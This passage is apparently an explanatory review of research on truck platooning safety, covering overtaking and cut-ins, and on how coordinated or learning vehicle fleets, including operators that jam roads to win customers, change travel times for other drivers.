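Other road trials add little about short gaps. The Alberta Motor Transport Association's *Cooperative Truck Platooning Systems Trial* (2022) covers 41 winter trips by two trucks on the highway between Calgary and Edmonton. The trucks drove 3 to 5 seconds apart. At 90 km/h, a 3-second gap is 75 metres, enough for a car to move in with more than a second both in front and behind. The operators did not allow platooning on snow-covered roads or in strong wind.

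*Truck Platooning Early Deployment Assessment Phase 2* (2023), a report from California's transport department, Caltrans, describes a planned American test that would have put four platooning trucks into long-haul service and studied how other vehicles behaved around them. The federal highway agency stopped the test before it produced any such data. Whenever the service brakes came on, the truck disabled the engine control that the platooning system relied on, and the driver had to reactivate it. A cut-in that required braking would have triggered the same fault. The research team and Volvo, which made the trucks, spent a year looking for a solution.

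### Overtaking on a motorway

Platoons with long gaps between their trucks are easier to move into but take longer to pass. In *Overtaking automated truck platoons*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Tongji University in Shanghai and the University of Leeds studied the second effect in a driving simulator with a moving cabin. Of the 38 drivers recruited, 35 finished. They drove on a divided motorway with two lanes each way and a limit of 120 km/h. The researchers asked them to imagine that they had half an hour to catch a train, but told them they could stay behind a platoon if passing felt risky.

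The platoons differed in speed, number of trucks and spacing. In half of the ordinary runs, another car drove in the overtaking lane ahead of the participant.

| Condition | Average time to overtake | Overtakes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Platoon at 80 km/h | 29.0 s | 97.9% |
| Platoon at 100 km/h | 41.7 s | 90.4% |
| Gaps of 5 m | 32.0 s | 96.1% |
| Gaps of 25 m | 38.3 s | 92.1% |
| No car ahead | 33.4 s | 99.3% |
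| Car ahead | 37.0 s | 88.9% |

Drivers took about seven seconds longer to pass five trucks than three, but completed about as many overtakes. A faster platoon also led to more speeding. Drivers' average speed exceeded the 120 km/h limit in about 30% of cases when the platoon travelled at 80 km/h, and in about 44% when it travelled at 100 km/h. Lin and colleagues suggest that drivers worried about running out of straight road, since each straight was only 2.4 km long. They recommend setting a speed limit for platoons that is lower than the 100 km/h China allows trucks.

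Nobody crashed in the ordinary runs. Each driver also did four runs in which the car ahead braked sharply when the driver was halfway past the platoon, and there were five crashes in about 140 of these runs. Drivers took longer to respond beside trucks 5 metres apart (2.25 seconds) than beside trucks 25 metres apart (1.75 seconds), perhaps because the unusual formation distracted them. Two of the crashes happened beside the closely spaced platoons and three beside the others, so there is no sign that the slower response caused more collisions, but five crashes are too few to rule it out.

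### Overtaking on a road with one lane each way

On such a road, the driver has to pass in the lane that oncoming traffic uses. In *Improving Compatibility of Truck Platooning with Existing Infrastructure*, Song, Freyre and Soe (2026) calculate how much clear road this takes. In their main example, the trucks travel at 20 metres a second (45 mph), the overtaking car at 25 and an oncoming car at 22. Each truck is 21 metres long, and the gap between trucks is 20 metres, or one second.

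Every extra truck therefore adds 41 metres to the platoon. The car is only 5 metres a second faster than the trucks, so passing each extra one takes about 8.2 seconds longer. In that time the car travels 205 metres and the oncoming car travels 180, so the driver needs another 385 metres of clear road.

The full calculation includes the lane changes, a cautious three-second gap before and after the pass, and a safety margin of 160 metres from the oncoming car. Passing a single truck takes 36 seconds and requires 1.9 km of clear road, while passing eight takes 94 seconds and 4.6 km. Few drivers could see that far, let alone judge the speed of an approaching car.

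Driving faster makes the pass much shorter, which gives an impatient driver a reason to speed. At 29 metres a second (65 mph), the car would need only about 4.6 seconds for each extra truck. Song and colleagues also find that a cautious driver is not always safer, because longer following distances and slower lane changes reduce the risk from the trucks but keep the car in the oncoming lane for longer. With gaps of one second between the trucks, a driver who has misjudged the pass cannot easily pull back in between them.

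One remedy is to limit the number of trucks in a platoon according to the road and the traffic. Song and colleagues wrote a program that simulates 10,000 drivers arriving behind a platoon and compares the clear road each needs to pass with the clear road available. It then adjusts the platoon's speed, spacing and length until a chosen share of the drivers either have enough room to pass or decide to stay behind.

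With a target of 75% on a straight, flat road, the program allows four trucks when 10 oncoming vehicles pass an hour and two trucks when 50 pass. Above that, not even a two-truck platoon meets the target. Bends are just as restrictive. With 30 oncoming vehicles an hour, a curve needs a radius of at least 200 km, which is practically a straight line. Even where a platoon meets the target, up to a quarter of drivers might pull out without enough clear road.

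Song and colleagues then simulated such rules on 25 miles of U.S. Highway 287 in Wyoming. On sections with one lane each way, where the rules often limited platoons to two trucks, delays were up to 150 seconds shorter than with unregulated platoons of eight. But the rules also increased simulated near-collisions from behind and during lane changes, because splitting the trucks into more platoons gave drivers more places to pull out and back in.

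### A platoon that opens a gap in advance

The same researchers designed a controller that lets a car pass a long platoon in stages. The trucks track the overtaking car and the oncoming vehicle, fit a curve to the recent positions of each, and predict where both will be. The software then looks for the latest moment at which the car can safely be back in its own lane:

position of oncoming vehicle − position of overtaking car = safety distance.

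If the car will have passed the whole platoon by that moment, the trucks can keep their spacing. Otherwise, the software calculates how far the car will be from the front of the platoon and uses that distance to identify which gap it can reach. The truck behind that gap slows down until the gap is large enough for the car, and the trucks further back slow with it.

The timing involves a compromise. If the truck starts early, the prediction is less reliable and the gap may open in the wrong place. If it starts late, it has to slow more abruptly, which disturbs the trucks behind. The software chooses the starting time t that minimises

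−α·t + β·E₁ + θ·E₂,

where E₁ is the error in opening the gap, E₂ is the disturbance to the following trucks, and α, β and θ are weights that the engineers choose. The minus sign rewards waiting for a better prediction.

In one simulated pass, the best plan began opening the gap at 16 seconds and finished at 47. A car gaining on the trucks by 5 metres a second would pass nearly four of them in those 31 seconds, so the platoon must prepare the gap long before the driver reaches it. The design also assumes that the driver follows its messages about when to pull out and where to merge. It helps a driver much less if they start overtaking, suddenly see an oncoming car and need a space at once. Song and colleagues acknowledge that heavy trucks may adjust too slowly in that case.

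### Do other drivers copy a platoon's short gaps?

A platoon might also endanger people who never try to pass it. In a review of earlier simulator experiments, Lin and colleagues report that drivers near a platoon tended to follow the car ahead more closely than usual, especially when the platoon's own gaps were shorter. Some drivers also accepted smaller gaps when changing lanes. Copying the platoon's spacing is dangerous because human drivers react more slowly than the platoon does.

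Lin and colleagues expected some imitation, with participants driving faster beside closely spaced trucks, but found no such effect. With five trucks, participants drove faster when the gaps were 25 metres, probably because the platoon was longer. This is not strong evidence against imitation, because the simulator kept the car ahead at a constant distance from the participant, so nobody could follow it more closely.

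Drivers who have just left a platoon may be at greater risk because they have spent the journey a few metres behind another vehicle. The experiments in the review involved people driving near platoons, so they don't show whether drivers keep following closely after they take back control, or for how long.

### When automated vehicles brake sooner than expected

An automated car's quick reaction can also cause problems for the driver behind. Suppose you follow a car at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) with a one-second gap of 25 metres, and you can see past it to a hazard further ahead. Both cars brake equally hard to a standstill. If the other driver is human and you both take 1.25 seconds to react, you start braking together and keep the whole gap. If the car is automated and brakes after 0.2 seconds, you start 1.05 seconds later than it does, so you need a gap of about 26 metres but have only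 25.

Your gap was too short in either case, but a human driver ahead would have reacted slowly enough to hide the mistake. This matters less behind a truck, because you usually can't see the hazard past it and have to wait for its brake lights anyway.

Earlier braking can also help the driver behind if the automated vehicle uses the extra time to brake more gently. If the driver copies the vehicle's braking 1.25 seconds late while its speed drops by 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 12.5 metres however hard the vehicle brakes. But when the vehicle brakes gently, the driver can brake harder than it does and lose less of the gap.

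Braking for no visible reason is harder for following drivers to anticipate. The Dutch trucks twice slowed for a "ghost", an object their sensors detected but that wasn't there. In one case, the truck slowed from 80 to 75.4 km/h before its driver pressed the accelerator. That braking was too mild to endanger an attentive driver following at a normal distance. However, Hogema and colleagues measured gaps and times to collision only between each truck and the vehicle ahead, so their results don't show how close the traffic behind came.

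This evidence therefore does not settle whether people run into automated vehicles more often than into other cars. A count of rear-end crashes is not enough, since human-driven cars are also hit from behind. The useful comparison is rear-end crashes per kilometre on similar roads, along with records of how hard the vehicle braked and whether there was a real hazard.

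## Does a coordinated fleet lengthen other drivers' trips?

A fleet that picks routes to save its own vehicles time can make other people's trips shorter or longer. In the simplest theory, where everyone drives between the same two places and always takes the quickest road, the fleet never makes other people's trips longer. But it can when drivers follow habits or are heading to different places. In a 2026 simulation of a German city, 40% of the vehicles learned the routes that were quickest for themselves, and everyone else's trips became 1.7% longer.

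A navigation app could run a much larger coordinated fleet than a robotaxi operator. Battifarano and Qian (2023), in *The Impact of Optimized Fleets in Transportation Networks*, estimate from surveys that 55% of American drivers use a navigation app owned by Google. Ride-hailing accounts for at most 14% of the distance driven in the largest American urban areas. The app's users would form a fleet only if Google chose routes to lower their average travel time, even when that meant sending some of them on slower routes. Battifarano and Qian argue that Google would have a commercial reason to do so.

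### A fleet among independent drivers

Researchers model a coordinated fleet sharing roads with independent drivers as a game. The number of cars is fixed, and each road gets slower as more cars use it. Each independent driver picks the quickest road, while the operator divides its cars between the roads to minimize their total travel time. The traffic settles when neither the operator nor any independent driver can do better by changing routes.

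Suppose a road carries x cars, f of which belong to the fleet, and takes t(x) minutes. Each extra car slows every car on the road by t′(x). An independent driver compares roads by t(x) alone. The operator compares them by

t(x) + f·t′(x),

because an extra car also delays the fleet's other cars on that road. A planner who wanted the lowest total time for everyone would use x in place of f. The operator therefore counts the delay to its own cars and ignores the delay to everyone else's. The more of the traffic it controls, the more its choices resemble the planner's.

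Wan (2012), in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*, proved that this partial self-restraint is enough to help everyone when separate, parallel roads join two places. Once the fleet is large enough to change the traffic at all, its average travel time and the independent drivers' travel time both fall below what they were without it. The independent drivers gain more than the fleet does, and both gains increase with the fleet's size.

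A standard example has two roads. Road A takes x hours when a fraction x of all the cars use it, and road B always takes one hour. Without a fleet, everyone uses A and takes an hour, since nobody would save time on B. Now let a fleet control a fraction T of the cars. The independent drivers stay on A, which is never slower than B. If the operator puts a fraction y of all the cars on A and the rest of its fleet on B, the fleet's total time is

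y(1 − T + y) + (T − y)·1.

The fleet's average time is lowest when y = T/2, so the operator sends half its cars to each road. Road A then carries 1 − T/2 of the traffic, and the independent drivers take 1 − T/2 hours. Half the fleet takes the same time and the other half takes a full hour, so the fleet's average is 1 − T/4 hours.

| Fleet share | Independent drivers | Fleet average | Average for all cars |
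|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 min | – | 60 min |
| 20% | 54 min | 57 min | 54.6 min |
| 50% | 45 min | 52.5 min | 48.8 min |
| 100% | – | 45 min | 45 min |

(Wan's proof requires every road to slow down as traffic grows, so a road that always takes an hour is a limiting case.)

The independent drivers save twice as much time as the average fleet car because none of them has to take road B. Wan shows that, with any number of parallel roads, every road the independent drivers still use carries less traffic than before, so only fleet cars use the roads that have become busier.

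This gives passengers a reason to leave the fleet. With a fleet share of 50%, someone who left would cut their average trip from 52.5 minutes to 45. But if many people left, the independent drivers' trips would get longer again. The operator needs some other way to keep its customers, such as sparing them the driving. Battifarano and Qian add that people who make many different trips may accept a slow route on some of them if they save time on average.

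### Why a small fleet may change nothing

In that example, even a tiny fleet shortens other drivers' trips, because no independent driver initially uses road B. When independent drivers use both roads, a small fleet may have no effect.

In the first section's example, 1,000 commuters choose between a long road that always takes 30 minutes and a short road that takes 10 minutes plus one for every 40 cars. Without a fleet, 200 of them use the long road, and both roads take 30 minutes. If an operator moves all 150 of its cars to the long road, the short road becomes quicker for a while. Independent drivers then switch from the long road to the short one until both take 30 minutes again, so the fleet has only taken their places on the long road.

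This continues until the fleet has more than 200 cars, when no independent drivers are left on the long road to switch back. An operator with 500 cars does best to send 350 of them the long way. The short road then carries 650 cars, and independent drivers take 26.3 minutes on it, while the fleet averages 28.9 minutes across both roads.

In Wan's two-road example, the fleet has an effect only if it makes up more than a tenth of the traffic. In *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024) find a threshold of about a quarter in an example with three roads. They also prove, under conditions close to Wan's, that increasing the fleet's share never makes traffic on parallel roads less efficient. The same was true in the one network they tried where roads branch and rejoin between the same two places, but whether it holds for all such networks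 is still an open question.

### When people are going to different places

In a city, cars on the same road have different destinations, and many of their drivers have no good alternative route. Battifarano and Qian constructed an example in which a fleet under these conditions saves itself time but slows traffic overall. The version below multiplies their flows by 100 and treats their travel costs as minutes.

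The northern road takes 50 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars. The southern road takes one minute for every 10 cars. Because of where they are going, 1,300 cars can use only the northern road and 275 only the southern one. Another 100 can use either. Without a fleet, all 100 choose the southern road, which takes 37.5 minutes while the northern one takes 63.

Now suppose one operator controls 100 of the cars tied to the northern road, all 275 tied to the southern road, and 5 of the 100 cars that can choose. It sends those 5 cars north.

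| Cars | Number | Change for each | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet cars sent north | 5 | +25.55 min | +127.75 min |
| Fleet cars tied to the southern road | 275 | −0.50 min | −137.50 min |
| Fleet cars tied to the northern road | 100 | +0.05 min | +5.00 min |
| Independent cars tied to the northern road | 1,200 | +0.05 min | +60.00 min |
| Independent cars that chose the southern road | 95 | −0.50 min | −47.50 min |

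The fleet saves 4.75 minutes in total and the independent drivers lose 12.5, so total travel time rises by 7.75 minutes. The operator has many cars on the southern road and few on the northern one, so it gives a lot of weight to delays in the south and almost none to the 1,200 independent drivers in the north. On parallel roads those drivers could have switched, but here they have no other route.

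The harm is less than a hundredth of one per cent of total travel time. Battifarano and Qian call the example contrived and leave open whether the same thing happens on real networks. The example does show that Wan's guarantee depends on everyone making the same journey. Wan mentions an earlier example, by Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses, in which two groups of drivers make different journeys. When one group forms a fleet, its own average trip gets longer, and so does the average for all drivers.

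Battifarano and Qian's results for two city road networks are more encouraging. They calculated the smallest fleet that could bring traffic to the system optimum, the lowest possible total travel time, while routing its cars only for their own benefit. That fleet was about a third of all vehicles in a small model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, and at most 83% in a much more detailed model of Pittsburgh. Total travel time fell by 3.8% in Sioux Falls and 1.2% in Pittsburgh. Independent drivers' travel time fell by 3.3% in Sioux Falls and 1.3% in Pittsburgh, compared with the same trips without a fleet.

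These are best cases, because the calculation also selected which trips the fleet would serve. In Sioux Falls, half of the fleet came from a tenth of the possible journeys. With a different choice of trips, a fleet of 79% of the vehicles could leave the city's traffic unchanged. A fleet's size therefore doesn't predict its effect well unless we also know where its cars are going.

### When drivers follow habits

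The independent drivers in these models know how long every road takes and always choose the quickest. Jamróz and colleagues simulated drivers who behave more like people. Each driver has a lasting preference for one of the two routes, which can outweigh a few minutes' difference, and sometimes picks a route at random. Drivers also learn slowly. After each trip, a driver updates the estimated travel time for that route to 80% of the old estimate plus 20% of the time the trip just took. The estimate for the other route stays the same, even if traffic there has changed.

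The two routes take

t_A = 5(1 + (q/500)²) and t_B = 15(1 + (q/800)²) minutes,

where q is the number of cars on the route. Suppose that 65% of the 1,000 drivers use A, which is close to what the study's model of human choice predicts. Route A then takes 13.5 minutes and route B 17.9, and the average trip is 15.0 minutes.

If everyone chose the quicker route, about 755 drivers would use A and both routes would take 16.4 minutes. With people's actual preferences, the average trip is well over a minute shorter because those who like B leave room on A. This average is close to the system optimum of 14.8 minutes, the lowest possible. But A is more than four minutes quicker than B, and a fleet can take advantage of that difference.

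Suppose a fleet replaces 100 of the drivers, and the other 900 don't change their routes, so 65% of them are still on A. The fleet does best by sending all its cars to A. Its average time falls from 15.0 minutes to 14.4, while the other drivers' average rises to 15.4. The result is different for larger fleets.

| Fleet share | Fleet cars sent to A | Fleet average | Other drivers' average | Average for all cars |
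|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.0 min | 15.0 min |
| 10% | 100 of 100 | 14.4 min | 15.4 min | 15.3 min |
| 25% | 180 of 250 | 14.9 min | 15.2 min | 15.1 min |
| 40% | 260 of 400 | 15.0 min | 15.0 min | 15.0 min |
| 60% | 370 of 600 | 15.0 min | 14.8 min | 14.9 min |

A small fleet can crowd onto A without slowing itself much. A large one would mostly delay its own cars, so it sends more of them to B and leaves A clearer for everyone else. At 60%, the pattern is the one in Wan's theorem: both groups save time, and the other drivers save more. (The fleet's own saving is only a few seconds, too small for the table to show.)

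The table covers a single day. In the full simulation, where people gradually adjust their choices, the turning point comes at a fleet share of about 25% instead of 40%. Below it, the fleet gains and the other drivers lose. The turning point is probably lower partly because some people move to B once A becomes slower, which brings the traffic closer to the optimum.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When Jamróz and colleagues weakened people's preferences, so that nearly everyone chose the route they expected to be quicker, the fleet shortened trips for its own members and for other drivers, who gained the most. When they reduced the number of cars on the road, the fleet shortened its own trips but lengthened other people's, and larger fleets lengthened them more. In very heavy traffic, belonging to the fleet made little difference.

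The simulated operator predicts people's choices perfectly, which is unrealistic. Jamróz and colleagues still expect stronger effects in real cities, where a fleet would have many more routes to exploit and people choose less consistently. They acknowledge that better traffic information could help human drivers. It would not necessarily shorten their trips, though. If everyone used it to choose the quicker of these two roads, the fleet would have less to exploit, but trips would already average 16.4 minutes before any fleet arrived.

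### When vehicles learn their own routes

Automated vehicles might also learn routes by trial and error, without an operator that plans for all of them. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, with 22 simulated vehicles and two routes. They started with human drivers who had all settled on the better route, where the average trip took 53 seconds. Then they replaced ten of the drivers with automated vehicles that had to learn which route to take. The best choice for these vehicles was the route the human drivers had settled on.

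Five of the seven learning algorithms had still not settled after 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years of daily commuting. The average trip for all 22 vehicles took 67 to 72 seconds with those five algorithms, compared with 54 and 57 seconds with the two that did settle.

A single learning vehicle solved the problem quickly. When several learned at once, they had difficulty because each vehicle's experiments changed the travel times the others were learning. Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five learning vehicles.

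The people in those tests never changed route. When Psarou and colleagues let them do so, even the two successful algorithms ended up in a worse pattern. Human drivers' trips then averaged 74 to 78 seconds, and automated vehicles' trips 65 to 66. The researchers designed this very small system to have a good and a bad stable pattern, so the size of the increase can't be used to predict delays in real traffic. In a later paper, *Collaboration Between the City and the Machine Learning Community is Crucial*, the group reports that learning often fails in complex networks too, and argues that cities should monitor and evaluate the routing algorithms that car companies propose.

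The same group ran a more realistic experiment in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026). They simulated 1,035 vehicles on the road network of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 306 combinations of start and destination. Human drivers chose among four routes for 300 simulated days. Automated vehicles then replaced 40% of these drivers and were trained for 10,000 simulated days, each to shorten only its own trip.

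In the 100 days that followed, the automated vehicles' trips were 3.7% shorter than those of the people they had replaced, and the remaining drivers' trips were 1.7% longer. On a 20-minute journey, that would save an automated vehicle about 45 seconds and cost a human driver about 20. The average for all vehicles fell by 0.5%, so a city that looked only at total travel time would have seen a slight improvement. That overall gain is uncertain, since it varied between the three repetitions by almost as much as its own size. The human drivers' loss was much more consistent, and it also appeared at the other shares of automated vehicles the team tested and in a model of the French town of Provins. (Rewarding the vehicles for causing less delay to others reduced it.)

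The experiment is limited evidence about coordinated fleets for two reasons. First, each vehicle learned for itself, so joint decisions did not cause the harm. The vehicles probably found routes that people had left underused, as the small fleet does in the two-route example. Second, the researchers held the human drivers' habits fixed after day 300. Real drivers would notice that their usual route had become slower, and some would switch. Switching could reduce their losses or, as the 22-vehicle experiment shows, increase them.

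### How extra capacity can lengthen trips

Automated vehicles can slow traffic even when nobody coordinates their routes and every driver knows the roads perfectly. Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, studied vehicles that differ from human-driven ones only in following more closely, so that a road can carry more of them. In their model, a road's travel time depends on

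h/m + a/M,

where h and a are the numbers of human-driven and automated cars using the road, m is its capacity when people drive every car, and M is its capacity when every car is automated. The sum measures how full the road is. If M is twice m, an automated car takes up half as much capacity as a human-driven one.

When everyone makes the same journey and automation raises capacity by the same proportion on every road, more automation never increases total travel time. In that case, replacing human-driven cars with automated ones has the same effect as taking cars off the road. But Mehr and Horowitz show that total travel time can rise if some roads gain more capacity than others.

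In a simple example, 4,000 drivers can take either of two routes to work. Each route includes one narrow street, which takes a minute for every 100 cars on it, and one wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow street comes first on one route and last on the other. A motorway link connects the routes halfway, so drivers can also use both narrow streets and avoid both wide roads. The link takes 1.5 minutes for every 100 cars on it.

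When all the drivers are human, 1,250 of them use the link and every trip takes 71.25 minutes. Now suppose that all the cars are automated and form platoons on the motorway link, which doubles its capacity but doesn't speed up traffic on the other roads. Crossing the link now takes 0.75 minutes for every 100 cars that use it. This attracts 2,000 drivers, who also use both narrow streets, and the added traffic there lengthens every trip to 75 minutes. No driver can save time by avoiding the link, but everyone would have a shorter trip if it were closed.

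This is a version of Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's trip longer. It is relevant to platoons because they are likely to add more capacity on motorways than on streets with junctions. An operator that controlled all 4,000 cars would shorten people's trips by sending fewer cars over the link, so the delay in this case comes from a lack of coordination.

### What decides which result applies

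Wan's theorem depends most on the assumption that drivers start in equilibrium, with no road quicker than another. A fleet can then save time only by moving some of its cars off the crowded roads, which helps the drivers who stay on them. But if habit has left one road quicker, a small fleet can save time by crowding onto it, which slows the drivers already there. Real drivers have habits, so the theorem is an unreliable guide to small fleets, though it becomes more useful as the fleet grows.

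It also matters whether the people who are delayed can take another route. The guarantee against harm requires everyone to make the same journey, which is not the case in a city. The lack of a guarantee does not mean that harm is likely, and in the Sioux Falls and Pittsburgh calculations a well-placed fleet helped both groups. To predict the effect of a particular fleet, a city would need to know which trips it serves, how drivers on those roads respond to delays, and what the operator is trying to achieve. The operator's aim matters because all these results concern vehicles routed to save time, not fleets that slow others down on purpose.

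These models all keep the number of trips fixed and leave out driving without passengers. Battifarano and Qian cite several studies of real traffic indicating that ride-hailing has increased congestion. The possible causes they list include empty cars looking for customers, stops to pick people up, and passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus or train. A robotaxi fleet could therefore lengthen other people's trips even if its choice of routes shortened them.

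## Can a fleet operator gain by making independent driving worse?

In theory, an operator that wants as many customers as possible can gain them by jamming a randomly chosen road each day and sending the customers most likely to leave along the clear one. Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025), in *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (CAV stands for connected and automated vehicle), show that this can bring every driver into the fleet, even those who dislike it, while lengthening the average trip. The evidence comes from mathematics and simulation, not from a real fleet, and the strategy fails if independent drivers can often tell which road is clear.

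In this section, delaying other drivers helps the operator win customers, whereas in the previous section the delay was only a side effect of fleets saving time.

### How drivers choose between the fleet and driving alone

In the model, several separate roads connect two places, and every car can drive itself. Each day a driver either picks a road independently or switches on the automated mode, in which the operator picks the road.

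Each driver has a personal weight for time spent in the fleet. With a weight of 0.7, ten minutes in the fleet feel like seven minutes of driving, perhaps because the driver can read. With a weight of 1.3, they feel like thirteen. A driver joins the fleet if

weight × average time in the fleet < expected time driving independently.

The operator can promise different members different average travel times. Jamróz and colleagues call the full list of promises an offer profile. The operator keeps each promise by varying which road that member takes from day to day. If the roads take 10 and 20 minutes, a member promised an average of 12 minutes takes the faster road on eight days out of ten.

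The promised times must average to the fleet's actual average travel time. With more than two roads, that may not be enough. Suppose three roads take 10, 20 and 30 minutes and carry a quarter, a half and a quarter of the fleet. The average is 20 minutes, but the operator can't promise 10 minutes to half its members and 30 to the other half, because only a quarter of the cars use the fastest road each day.

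If nobody's weight is above 1, the operator can keep every driver by copying the routes people would have chosen independently. The operator may also be able to improve traffic. In one of the paper's scenarios, two roads both take 23.3 minutes when everyone drives independently. (The paper's times have no units, so the figures here multiply them by ten and treat them as minutes.) Dividing the cars equally between the roads gives times of 20 and 25 minutes and the lowest possible average. Half the drivers have a weight of 1, and the operator always gives them the faster road. The others have a weight of 0.8 or less, so 25 minutes in the fleet feel like 20 at most. Nobody gains by leaving, and the average trip falls to 22.5 minutes.

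Drivers with weights above 1 are harder to attract to the fleet. If the operator routes its cars the same way every day, these drivers can take the fastest road themselves, so the fleet can't offer them a faster trip.

### Jamming a road at random

The operator can get round this with a mixed strategy, which means keeping two or more routing plans and picking one at random each day.

In an invented example, two identical roads each take 10 minutes to drive when they carry 20% of the traffic, 15 minutes at 50% and 30 minutes at 80%. Eighty percent of drivers are keen on the fleet, with a weight of 0.6, and the other 20% are reluctant, with a weight of 1.5. The operator can split the traffic evenly, or it can toss a coin each morning to choose one road for all the keen members and send the reluctant ones down the other.

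| Routing | Drivers | Time in the fleet | Feels like | Expected time driving independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Keen | 15 min | 9 min | 15 min |
| Even | Reluctant | 15 min | 22.5 min | 15 min |
| Random jam | Keen | 30 min | 18 min | 20 min |
| Random jam | Reluctant | 10 min | 15 min | 20 min |

The reluctant drivers leave under even routing, but with the random jam everyone prefers the fleet, because an independent driver is equally likely to have a 10-minute or a 30-minute trip. The average trip time rises from 15 to 26 minutes.

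The keen members are now worse off than before the fleet existed, when they drove for 15 minutes, but they stay because leaving would be even worse. The coin toss is essential because if the operator jammed the same road every day, independent drivers would take the other road and arrive in 10 minutes, and both groups would leave the fleet.

The paper's own scenario is milder. Each road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 10% of the traffic on it. Nine-tenths of the drivers have a weight of 0.7 and the rest a weight of 1.3. With a random jam, the roads take 19 and 11 minutes, which feel like 13.3 minutes to the keen members on the jammed road and 14.3 to the reluctant ones on the other. An independent driver expects 15 minutes, the same as under even routing. The operator therefore attracts the reluctant tenth without making independent driving slower on average, because it knows which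 road will be jammed and independent drivers don't. The average trip still rises from 15 minutes to 18.2.

Jamróz and colleagues also describe how a new operator could reach this point. It starts by copying people's existing routes, and the keen drivers join. It then sends its whole fleet down one of the two roads, chosen at random each day, while the remaining drivers split evenly between them. Finally, it offers those drivers the clear road, which at first feels like a 13.7-minute trip to them, compared with 15 minutes for driving themselves. They don't model how long each step would take.

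### Travel times with two peaks

On an ordinary road, most trips take about the same time, but trips on a few bad days take much longer. A graph of travel times therefore has one peak and a long tail. Random jamming produces two peaks, one near the travel time on an empty road and one near the travel time in heavy congestion.

This makes it hard to decide when to set off. If the chance of a jam is p, a driver should allow for the longer trip when

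p × cost of a minute late > (1 − p) × cost of a minute early.

If being late is twice as bad as being early, as the paper assumes, it makes sense to leave early only when the chance of a delay is above one in three. An accident that blocks the road once a month is much less likely than that on any given day, so most people would set off at the usual time and occasionally be late. In the illustration, the chance of a delay is one in two every day, so independent drivers would leave 30 minutes before they were due and arrive 20 minutes early half the time. Counting that waiting raises the average time lost on an independent trip from 20 minutes to 30. The model assumes that fleet members avoid the wait, because the operator knows each day's traffic and can pick them up at the right time.

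### Fleets that set out to delay others

An earlier simulation had already suggested that harmful routing could win customers. In the two-route study that the previous section describes, Jamróz and colleagues also tested a malicious fleet, which tries to make other drivers' trips as long as possible whatever the cost to itself. A disruptive fleet puts a limit on that cost. It minimises

its own total travel time − 9 × other drivers' total travel time,

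so it will lose up to nine minutes to cost other drivers one.

On two identical roads, a malicious fleet does the most damage by putting all its cars on whichever road has more independent drivers. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (Jamróz and Kucharski, 2025) gives an example with 50 fleet cars and 25 independent drivers on each road. With that even split, the fleet can choose either road, but if one has slightly more independent drivers, the whole fleet goes there. As people learn to avoid that road, the fleet can follow them. In the paper's simulation, large malicious fleets made traffic swing back and forth between the routes and lengthened everyone's trips, including their own.

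The researchers then let drivers switch in and out of the fleet. Drivers considered switching only if they expected to gain more than a minute, and an expected gain of ten minutes gave them a 50% chance of switching that day. Across a range of settings, the malicious and disruptive fleets ended with the largest shares of traffic. A selfish fleet did slightly better than one that minimised everyone's travel time, and an altruistic fleet, which minimised only other drivers' time, did worst.

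The researchers fixed each fleet's strategy in advance, so the result doesn't show that a company looking for customers would discover the harmful ones. The operator's perfect forecasts of people's choices are also unrealistic.

### What the strategy depends on

Independent drivers need only modest information to defeat the random jam. In the illustration, a driver who guesses the clear road correctly on a fraction p of days expects a trip of 30 − 20p minutes. A coin toss gives 20 minutes. Above 60% accuracy, keen members do better by driving themselves, and above 75% the reluctant ones do too. In the paper's scenario, the reluctant tenth would start to leave at 59%. (If many people left and took the clear road, it would fill up, so not all of them would gain this much.)

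Live traffic data could easily be that accurate, but it might not reach everyone in time, because people who set off before the fleet see two clear roads. The company that provides the data might also choose the fleet's routes, in which case it would control both the jam and what drivers know about it. Jamróz and Kucharski point out that subscribers of a commercial navigation service can form a fleet if they follow its directions.

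The model also assumes that drivers who use automated driving must let the operator choose their road, and the strategy relies heavily on this. Suppose a keen driver in the illustration could use the automated mode and still choose the road. Even a blind guess would give an average trip of 20 minutes, which would feel like 12, while the fleet's jammed road feels like 18. The keen members would leave the fleet. A rival operator could attract them in the same way, and if it knew which road was jammed, it could offer them the clear one.

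The operator must also know who is reluctant. Jamróz and colleagues suggest estimating each person's weight from past behaviour, and note that mistakes would lose customers. A keen member could also cut their travel time from 30 minutes to 10 by pretending to be reluctant, but if many did this, the clear road would become congested.

Finally, the model assumes that the operator puts customer numbers ahead of costs. This makes some sense if the members own their cars. For a robotaxi company, raising the average trip from 15 minutes to 26 would cut the number of passengers each car could carry per hour by about 40%. The paper suggests that an operator with the whole market could look for the lowest-cost routing that kept everyone from leaving, but it does not solve this problem.

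None of these studies documents a real fleet that jams roads to win customers. Jamróz and colleagues present it as a risk in a future market and urge governments to consider regulating that market. The strategy looks hard to sustain in a city with several operators and good public traffic data. It is more plausible where one company supplies both the automated driving and the directions.

### Can a city tell what a fleet is doing?

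A city can use traffic counts to work out where a fleet's cars went only if it already knows how many cars the fleet has and what the operator is trying to achieve. Jamróz and Kucharski proved when the city can do this.

Suppose two roads each take 10 minutes plus one minute for every 10 cars. The city counts 55 cars on one and 45 on the other, and knows that 30 of these 100 cars belong to a selfish fleet. As the previous section explained, a selfish operator compares roads by t(x) + f·t′(x), the travel time plus the delay that an extra car causes to the fleet's other cars. If it uses both roads, it divides its cars so that this figure is the same on each. The only division that does this puts 10 of its cars on the busier road and 20 on the other.

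The method works for any fleet that gives more weight to its own travel time than to other people's, including malicious and disruptive fleets. It fails for a fleet that minimises everyone's travel time, because that fleet would bring each road to 50 cars however the independent drivers had divided, and the counts would not show which cars were on which road.

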